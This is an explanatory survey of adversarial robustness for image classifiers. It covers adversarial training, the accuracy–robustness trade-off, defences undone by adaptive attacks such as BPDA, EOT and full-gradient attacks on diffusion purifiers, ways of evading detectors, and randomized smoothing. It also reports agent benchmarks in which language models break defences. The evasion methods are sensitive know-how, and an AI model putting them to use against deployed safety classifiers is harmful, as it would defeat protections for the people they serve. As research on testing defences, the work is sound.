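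Images collected from the web come with captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues therefore used the text encoder from a CLIP-style model, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. They kept the text encoder fixed and trained an image encoder to match each picture to its own caption rather than to others in the batch. The inner attack altered the picture to worsen the match. This kind of training produces a robust image encoder that other systems can reuse.

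Their experiments separate the effects of size and data better than the history of CIFAR-10 does. On standard ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images, roughly doubling the number of weights in a transformer raised robust accuracy under PGD from 52.5% to 54.7%, but doubling it again added only 0.2 points. When they trained the middle-sized network on a broader set of 13 million images, without increasing the number of images it saw during training, it gained 1.4 points. The larger network then clearly outperformed it, so extra size was useful only with enough varied data.

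The largest model, with 1,013 million weights, reached 71.0% accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255. The previous best in the paper's comparison reached 59.6%. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 83.9% against 78.9%. The 71.0% is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores because the ImageNet bound is half as large and the images and classes are different.

The model needed about 12 times as much computation as the previous best, and Wang and colleagues estimate that ordinary one-stage training on the same data would have needed about 250 times as much. They saw no sign of a plateau as they increased network size, data and training time together. Increasing size alone, however, seems to require a lot of extra computation for a small gain. Their two largest runs used the same number of images. The smaller model, with 304 million weights, reached 69.8%, and more than tripling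 the number of weights added 1.2 points.

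## The loss of accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 against attacks of increasing size. Accuracy on unaltered images was 92.20% with ordinary training, 89.64% with an ℓ∞ bound of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. At the largest bound, leaving half of the training images unaltered raised this accuracy by about 5 points but lowered accuracy on attacked images by about 4 points.

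Adversarial training can improve accuracy on ordinary images when training images are scarce. It did so on small subsets of MNIST, probably because the altered digits worked as extra training data. With the full training sets, it reduced accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or caused by current training methods and datasets.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

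Tsipras and colleagues argued that accuracy and robustness can require different features, and proved it for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Every other feature is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero for class +1 and below zero for class −1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. The sign of any one of them gives the right class only 51.2% of the time, but the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features, which together predict the class better than the reliable one.

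An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move the averages from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The weak features then indicate the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same change has no real effect on the reliable feature, which would have to move by 2 to reach the other class's value.

A classifier could try to use both kinds of feature, but the theorem limits what it can gain. If the reliable feature is right with probability p, then:

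robust accuracy ≤ clean error × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Of 100 typical examples, the reliable feature is right on 95 and wrong on 5. If an attacker reverses the weak features of one of the 95, the result looks just like an unaltered example of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier can get the altered example right only if it would get the unaltered one wrong. At 99% clean accuracy it makes one error in 100, so it gets at most one of the 5 unaltered examples wrong, and therefore at most 19 (a fifth) of the 95 altered ones right.

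A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% accuracy under attack. If its clean accuracy is 95%, the limit rises to 95%, which it can reach by using only the reliable feature. More data would not raise these limits, because they apply even when the exact probabilities are known.

Tsipras and colleagues found some sign of the same mechanism in real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels almost uncorrelated with the digit, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. This is a very simple task, though, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much accuracy a robust network must lose on photographs.

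### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes do not overlap, unlike the two classes in the artificial task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual bound of 0.031. On a simplified version of ImageNet, after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, the smallest distance was 0.180, compared with a bound of 0.005.

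They then proved that a perfect classifier is possible if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other class, and the classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If an attacker changes a cat picture by less than r, the result is still less than r from a genuine cat picture and more than r from any dog picture, so the classifier still labels it "cat". The proof does not provide a usable classifier, because nobody has every possible image of each class.

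Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images. It classified 100.00% of them correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. A standard network can therefore be both accurate and robust on these images, but the result does not show that training can produce such a network without using the test images.

Distances within a sample are weak evidence about whole classes. If someone drew 60,000 examples from the artificial task above, any two from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, 50 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the distance test, but the 19% limit would still apply. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect results on new images, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter much on the test sets. Real classes do sometimes come too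 close. Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of CIFAR-10 images that no longer clearly showed their labelled class after a change of at most 8/255.

Comparing results on training and test images gives better evidence that the training is to blame. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of its training images, and about 93% of them under a 10-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network was accurate and fairly robust on images it had seen, but much less so on new ones. An ordinary network's accuracy on unattacked images fell much less, from 100% in training to 93.81% in testing.

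Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, helped somewhat. With TRADES at its strongest stability setting, adding dropout raised accuracy under PGD from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.69%, still 9 points below the ordinary network's. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the best clean accuracy with robust training and dropout was 95.19%, close to the ordinary network's 96.66%.

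### What more data changed

If a shortage of data causes much of the loss, adding images should raise both clean and robust accuracy. This happened on CIFAR-10, where the record models from 2018 to 2024 gained about 6.5 points of clean accuracy as their robust accuracy rose. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer also improved on both measures when they added generated images.

RobustBench also lists ordinary and robust networks of the same design, WideResNet-28-10. The ordinary one has 94.78% clean accuracy. A robust one trained with 20 million generated images has 92.44% clean accuracy, only 2.3 points less, and 67.31% robust accuracy. Another robust one, trained with 10 million, has higher clean accuracy, 93.69%, but lower robust accuracy, 63.89%. The ordinary network might also improve with millions of generated images, so robust training may reduce clean accuracy by more than these gaps.

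Most of the loss researchers saw in 2018 therefore seems to have come from the training methods and data of the time. Some trade-off may still be unavoidable, since changing the weight on stability in TRADES improves accuracy on either ordinary images or adversarial examples at the expense of the other.

### How large the gap is

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's score for comparison. *VanillaBench* compares 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models, using five reference scores. Three come from public leaderboards of ordinary models: the best score, the median score and the median of the ten best. The fourth is the best score published by the year the robust model appeared. The fifth is the score of an ordinary model with the same or a related architecture.

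The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average. The last column covers only the ten models with the highest AutoAttack scores on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Below best ordinary model | Below median ordinary model | Below same or related architecture | Below same architecture only | Ten most robust, below best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
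| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

The ten most robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images than the median ordinary model trained without extra data. The gap ranges from 4.56 percentage points on ImageNet to 15.13 on CIFAR-100.

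The measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinary model a robust model is compared with. Someone choosing a model to deploy may want a comparison with the best one available. But the best ordinary models often have newer architectures and much more training data, so the gap reflects those differences as well as the effect of robustness. Comparing models with the same architecture removes the first difference. On the ℓ2 benchmark, for example, the most robust model has 95.51% clean accuracy, which is 3.99 points below the best ordinary model but 0.17 points above the ordinary model with the same architecture.

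Of the 184 architectural matches that *VanillaBench* could make, 94 use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact one. The 17.47-point gap on CIFAR-100 looks too large for this reason. The reference score for the most robust model there works out at 95.34%, which is exactly what the same stand-in network scores on the much easier CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 13.96-point gap for exact matches is more reliable, though it covers only ten models.

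Extra training data also makes it harder to compare robust models with ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* is meant to separate ordinary models that used extra data from those that did not, but CoCa, an image-and-text model trained on far more than ImageNet, has the best ImageNet score in both groups, at 91.00%. Many robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on millions of generated images that were not used to train the ordinary models matched with them.

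Despite these problems, the gaps are shrinking. On ImageNet, the average robust model published in 2019 was about 25 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model of that year. For robust models published in 2024, the average gap was about 14 points.

### A 2026 training method

Some researchers try to reduce the loss of accuracy by changing which examples the model trains on. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that the model classifies correctly but misclassifies after a very small attack, a tenth of the usual bound. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected the finished model's robustness and could improve its clean accuracy, but weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

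The RAAT method therefore uses weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary. It also adds a consistency term to the loss. The trainer makes two versions of an image, for instance by cropping it differently, then attacks both and blends the results. The term is lower when the model's output on this blend matches the blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions.

Compared with plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rose from 50.96% to 51.76%, but clean accuracy rose only from 87.49% to 87.54%, less than the variation between training runs. A variant with a different loss reached 52.10% robust accuracy on the larger network but lowered clean accuracy to 82.80%.

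These gains are small compared with those from extra data. The WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images is about 5 points more accurate on clean images and 15 points more accurate under attack than the one trained with RAAT. The two approaches could be combined, but Wang and colleagues did not test RAAT with generated images.

### Mixed classifiers

Another approach is to keep an ordinary network and combine it with a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities that the two networks give to each class:

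mixed probability = (1 − α) × ordinary probability + α × robust probability

The robust network's weight, α, is between 0.5 and 1. The method first converts the ordinary network's output to a probability of 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. The ordinary network then cannot change the robust network's answer if the robust network's top class leads the next by more than (1 − α)/α in probability.

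With α = 0.8, for example, the required lead is 0.25. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, and the ordinary network predicts "dog", the mixed scores are 0.48 for "cat" and 0.44 for "dog", so the answer is "cat". If the robust network instead gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.35, the mixed scores are 0.40 and 0.48, and the answer changes to "dog".

This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when right than when wrong. Even the correct answers they give under attack usually have a larger lead over the second choice than the wrong answers they give on unaltered images. The ordinary network can therefore correct many of those mistakes without giving the attacker much control. Bai and colleagues widen the difference in confidence with a formula that has three adjustable numbers, and neither network needs further training.

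On CIFAR-10, a mixed classifier combined an ordinary network (98.50% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy) with a robust one (93.27% and 71.07%). It had 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The gain in clean accuracy over the robust network was larger on CIFAR-100, from 75.22% to 83.08%, while robust accuracy fell only from 42.67% to 41.80%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.56 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.06.

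Converting the ordinary network's output to 0s and 1s removes its gradient, so Bai and colleagues computed their attacks on a smooth substitute for the mixed classifier. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, caused no further errors, a good sign that gradient masking had not inflated the scores.

Running every image through both networks took about 25% more computation than using the robust network alone on CIFAR-10, and twice as much on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues' transformer, a single network, has since achieved higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

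Whether the remaining loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends partly on how common attacks are. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, the mixed classifier makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary network if attackers have altered more than about 4.5% of the images. For the robust network alone, the threshold is about 7%. This comparison counts all errors equally, but a moderation service may weigh a false alarm very differently from a missed unsafe image.

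## Defences that failed under stronger attacks

Bai and colleagues attacked a smooth substitute for their mixed classifier so that gradient masking would not inflate its measured robustness. Many other developers did not account for hidden or distorted gradients, so they reported robust accuracy that was too high. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks. Adversarial training has mostly kept its claimed robustness in these tests, while many other defences have lost most or all of theirs.

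### Three sources of gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner traced obfuscated gradients to non-differentiable steps, randomness, and very deep or repeated computation.

Rounding, for example, is a non-differentiable step. Suppose a defence rounds both inputs of the two-input classifier, with weights (2, −1), to one decimal place. Moving an input slightly usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the classifier is no more robust. Changing the cat at (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7) still lowers the score to −0.1 and changes the answer to "dog", because these numbers already have only one decimal place and rounding leaves them unchanged.

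Other defences resize each picture by a random amount or switch off random neurons. Every run then produces a different gradient, and a change that fools the model in one run may fail in the next.

Defences that run a network many times in a row can make gradients vanish or explode. Over 100 passes, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth each time ends up at less than 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by a tenth each time ends up almost 14,000 times larger. In both cases, rounding errors can hide the gradient's useful direction.

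### How evaluators check for it

Some test results show that an attack isn't working properly. With no limit on the perturbation size ε, an attacker can replace the whole picture, so robust accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is failing. A larger ε should also make an attack more successful, and PGD should beat a single gradient step. Random search should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses, and black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones. A defence can pass all these checks and still mask its gradients.

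Once evaluators know which part of a defence blocks the gradient, they can usually work around it. For a non-differentiable step, they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged but computes the gradient as if the step were a similar smooth function. In the rounding example, the substitute function returns its input, which gives the correct gradient, (2, −1). For a randomised defence, evaluators average the gradients from many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

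### Nine defences in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. The defences' developers had claimed white-box robustness for all nine but had not proved it. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the threat models the developers had chosen. The table shows some of the results.

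| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy after re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In its developers' own tests, the adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network, which suggested that the white-box attack was weak. Re-testing with a stronger attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The developers had trained the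 network against a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a stronger one.

The paper that introduced the random resizing defence dismissed an attack that accounted for more of its random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging gradients over those choices broke the defence, even when an attack had to succeed ten times out of ten to count.

One defence, Defense-GAN, was only partly broken. It replaces each handwritten digit with the nearest one that a generative model can produce, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not bring their accuracy below the claimed level. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

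### Thirteen more in 2020

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences to find out whether these tests were good enough. They circumvented all thirteen using existing techniques, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a model without the defence. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an older one, without adapting the attack to the new defence.

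k-Winners-Take-All, for example, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide. The developers had done this on purpose to stop gradient-based attacks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, which smoothed out the jumps. The accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this defence fell from 50.0% to 0.16% on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training gives the same network about 47% under AutoAttack, so the defence had ruined the protection it was meant to improve.

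Another of the thirteen defences took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. These operations cancel out mathematically, but computing them makes the gradients unstable. Attacks succeeded once both operations were removed.

Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that evaluators cannot automate adaptive attacks. They did not dismiss every idea behind the defences. Some version of these ideas might improve robustness, but its developers would have to show this against a strong adaptive attack.

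### Failures on RobustBench

Some defences fail even a standard test. On RobustBench, ClusTR has 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Of the 98 defended models listed for the usual ℓ∞ bound, five have robust accuracy below 10%. One is a k-Winners-Take-All network whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% with extra restarts.

Other defences pass AutoAttack and fail only under an adaptive attack. MeanSparse, the add-on to Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, removes small deviations of internal features from their average values. When evaluators attacked the network using a smooth substitute for this step, its score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, and the score of a second network with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%. Without the add-on, the two networks score 73.71% and 71.07%, so the apparent gains disappeared.

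Accuracy fell further for a defence that adds a neural ODE, a layer that solves a differential equation, to an existing network. The defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% against adversarial examples computed on the existing network, which scores 66.56% on its own.

### Purification with diffusion models

Purification means removing the attacker's changes before an ordinary classifier sees the picture. PixelDefend was an early attempt. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model in three steps:

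1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model in many small steps.
3. Classify the result.

The first step computes

noisy picture = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

where x is the incoming picture and z is random noise. The more noise the defender adds, the closer α gets to zero. For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 of the 255 brightness steps, five times the usual attack bound of 8.

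Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked pictures easier to tell apart, and usually brings them closer together. Enough noise should therefore mask the attack, but too much also masks the object, and the diffusion model may then replace it with something else.

DiffPure was attractive because it works with an existing classifier and is not tied to one kind of attack, whereas adversarial training largely is. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. The robust accuracy was 5.4 percentage points higher than that of the best adversarially trained network of the same design trained without extra images. They noted that purification was too slow for real-time use.

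### Re-testing DiffPure

Diffusion purifiers use randomness and run many denoising steps. Computing an exact gradient through all the steps requires storing intermediate results from each one, which can take an impractical amount of memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory, but in practice the numerical solver introduces errors.

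Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a better way to approximate the purifier's gradients. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed gradients through a shortened version of the purifier and used them to attack the full one. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged the gradients over 20 runs. DiffPure's robust accuracy under this attack was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients instead.

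They also re-tested defences that other researchers had evaluated with BPDA. GDMP and ADP are diffusion-based purifiers, while DISCO uses a different kind of model.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy under BPDA | Robust accuracy with gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA works only if the substitute resembles the step it replaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on clean pictures. Blurring and JPEG compression change a picture little, so an attacker can ignore them when computing the gradient. Diffusion purifiers make much larger changes, so ignoring them gives a misleading gradient.

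The adjoint method had also made the neural-ODE defence look more robust than it was. When Lee and Kim attacked a version of it with exact gradients, its robust accuracy was 49.28%, below the 53.69% of the underlying network without the defence.

Other re-tests of DiffPure gave similar results. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate estimate of 45.83%. *ADBM* (2024) reports that increasing the added noise from 100 to 150 steps raises accuracy under attack from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowers clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. By these figures, DiffPure is somewhat less robust than TRADES, which kept 53.08% under AutoAttack, though the attacks differ and the DiffPure tests often use only a few hundred images.

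### What protects a diffusion purifier

The remaining robustness comes mostly from randomness. Nie and colleagues saw a sign of this in 2022, when removing noise without new random numbers gave a robust accuracy of 39.86% instead of 70.64%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would use. They compared two versions of DiffPure, one that draws random numbers both when it adds noise and when it removes it, and one that draws them only when it adds noise. When the attacker knew only the numbers for adding noise, the first version kept much of its robustness, but the second lost almost all of it. The first version's robustness collapsed only when the attacker knew the numbers for both stages.

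Knowing the random numbers helped the attacker a great deal, which suggests that the noise was not removing the attack. Liu and colleagues concluded that diffusion purifiers mainly prevent the attacker from finding the best direction, and may be poor at removing the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports this with maps of how purifiers respond to small changes, which suggest that purification rarely restores the original picture. An attacker would not normally know the random numbers in advance, so the experiment is better evidence of how the defence works than of the risk in use.

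An attacker can also get past a random defence by trying repeatedly. If an altered picture gets through a purifier one time in five, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting it through at least once. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested was so random that when they submitted the same unaltered pictures repeatedly, it misclassified them 5–10% of the time.

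In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that testing each adversarial example with a single purification understates this risk. They also argued that averaging gradients over all possible purifications can mislead an attack, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications.

In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu disagreed with the second point. They found errors in all the earlier programs for computing exact gradients through diffusion purifiers. Some averaged too few runs, and some could use slightly different time steps when computing the gradient than when purifying the picture. With the errors corrected, ordinary gradient attacks worked better than those designed for diffusion purifiers. AutoAttack also did much better than in earlier tests. Lee and Kim had advised against it after finding it weaker than PGD against DiffPure.

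Kassis and colleagues then counted the defence as failing on an image if any of several purifications led to a wrong answer. By this measure, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. The measure is strict because it also counts mistakes caused by the purifier's own noise, but it suits a system that allows repeated attempts.

One suggested defence, purifying each picture several times and taking a majority vote, restored part of the robustness against norm-bounded attacks. Even with the vote, smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels reduced accuracy to nearly zero. These changes do not follow the usual norm bounds, so the result does not contradict the higher accuracy reported under ℓ∞ attacks.

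Testing a purifier well takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack through a substitute network did no more damage than random noise, a result that could easily have been mistaken for robustness. A successful attack on a weaker purifier, with only nine denoising steps, took two days on two high-end processors. The estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%.

### Newer purifiers

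Several researchers who exposed these weaknesses also proposed improvements. Lee and Kim purify the picture several times, gradually increasing the noise. Liu and colleagues train the diffusion model on adversarial examples so that it learns to remove them, and report that this consistently improved robustness.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, accept that many earlier claims were too high. Their purifier adjusts the picture repeatedly, using denoised versions made at different noise levels. Heavy noise hides more of the attack but loses detail, while light noise keeps detail but may also keep some of the attack. With two versions, each adjustment moves the picture towards

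target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

where γ controls how much detail to restore. Wesego and Rooshenas report better robustness than earlier purifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, though ℓ2 attacks were harder to resist. They attacked the whole purifier, including its repeated adjustments, and found that gradients that skip this loop can greatly exaggerate robustness.

Some recent evaluations are less thorough. *NADD* (2026) still tests its new purifier with the adjoint method where exact gradients are impractical. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to compute exact gradients with memory that does not grow with the number of purification steps. If it works as described, evaluators will have less reason to use approximations. DiffPure's reported scores turned out to need caution, and so do those of newer purifiers that outside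 researchers have not yet attacked.

### Detecting adversarial examples

Some defences are designed to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. Adversarial examples often have unusual statistics, which makes detection look easier than correct classification. But those statistics may come from the particular attack, and an attacker who knows the test can avoid them.

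*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on feature squeezing, which compares a model's outputs for a picture and for simplified copies of it. The attacks defeated both the individual simplifications and the combined test. They also defeated a combination of other detection methods, which was not much harder to fool than the individual methods.

One of the nine ICLR papers from 2018 detected adversarial examples using local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on an input's distances to its neighbours. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The method missed them, even though the attack was not adapted to evade detection.

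A later method adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the classifier's scores change by an unusual amount. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. It caught both PGD and attacks that look for the smallest change. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in its wrong answer, while smallest-change attacks stop so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the answer.

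They therefore made the scores of each altered picture match those of a genuine picture from another class. The detection rate fell to 17%, or 10% for a version that used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, every altered picture fooled the classifier and the method detected none of them, so it flagged more ordinary pictures than adversarial ones.

### Untested defences and automated attacks

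The re-tested defences were not a random sample, because researchers often chose ones that illustrated a particular idea, and some probably looked weak. Still, even defences whose developers had run adaptive tests did badly when re-tested in 2020. An evaluator needs only one working attack to refute a developer's claim, which has to hold for every attack in the threat model. When nobody outside the development team has attacked a defence, its reported robust accuracy is best treated as a loose upper bound, especially if the defence blocks gradients, uses randomness or runs a long computation.

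Many defences remain untested partly because adaptive attacks take expert work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured whether language-model agents could carry out these attacks. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must write a program that alters the pictures within a norm bound. The attack succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered pictures falls below half its clean accuracy.

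In the version published at ICML 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their strongest group of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Among individual models, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

In the earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on real defences, got 31 of the 51 to run in a standard form and obtained usable gradients for 22, but completed successful PGD attacks on only 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked.

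Some implementations in this benchmark may be simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one does not prove that the published defence is broken. Some of the defences also had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much. But the 37% comes from models available by mid-2025 and probably understates what current agents can do. Even in the early tests, model fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so a developer can now afford to try at least a basic automated attack before publishing a robustness claim.

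## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing proves, for an individual image, that no change below a certain ℓ2 length can alter the model's answer. The proof doesn't depend on known attacks failing, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. Gradient masking cannot inflate the guarantee because the proof doesn't use gradients.

The method starts with any existing network, which researchers call the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the picture:

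g(x) = argmax over c of P( f(x + z) = c ),  where z ~ N(0, σ²I)

Randomized smoothing adds a separate random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. At σ = 0.5, this typically shifts a value by half the range between black and full brightness. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the changes it guards against usually have a length of 3 or less. An attacker's change therefore barely alters the collection of noisy pictures given to f.

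### The certified radius

Lécuyer and colleagues used smoothing to certify an ImageNet classifier before 2019, but their guarantee was smaller than it needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest one possible. Suppose f gives the most common class with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB. Then g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 length below

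R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard Gaussian falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If pA is 0.99, pB can be at most 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, "cat" and "dog". If f answers "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies of a picture, an attacker who adds a change δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The share of "cat" answers falls fastest if all the "dog" answers lie at the far end of the cloud, in the direction of the move. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that this arrangement is the worst possible. The boundary between the classes is then a flat surface at right angles to δ, and the share of "cat" answers after the move is

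Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, the share of "cat" answers is 91% after a move of 0.5 and 63% after a move of 1.0. It falls to 50% at 1.16, where "dog" can win the vote. Any other base classifier with the same pA would lose "cat" answers more slowly.

The same worst case shows that the radius is tight, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier has exactly these probabilities and a smoothed version that changes its answer. Certifying a larger radius would require knowing more about the network than pA and pB.

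For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. The cat at (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.8 with weights (2, −1), so it is 0.8/√5, or about 0.36, from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labels about 76% of noisy copies "cat", and from that share the formula gives the same radius of 0.36.

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so their true radius can be larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues tested how much larger by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD. They found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the certified pictures, and within twice the radius for 53%. The certified radius is therefore at least half the true radius for more than half of these pictures.

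### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so the certification algorithm estimates it by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the picture and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it gives the candidate class.
3. Use this count to compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 99.9%.
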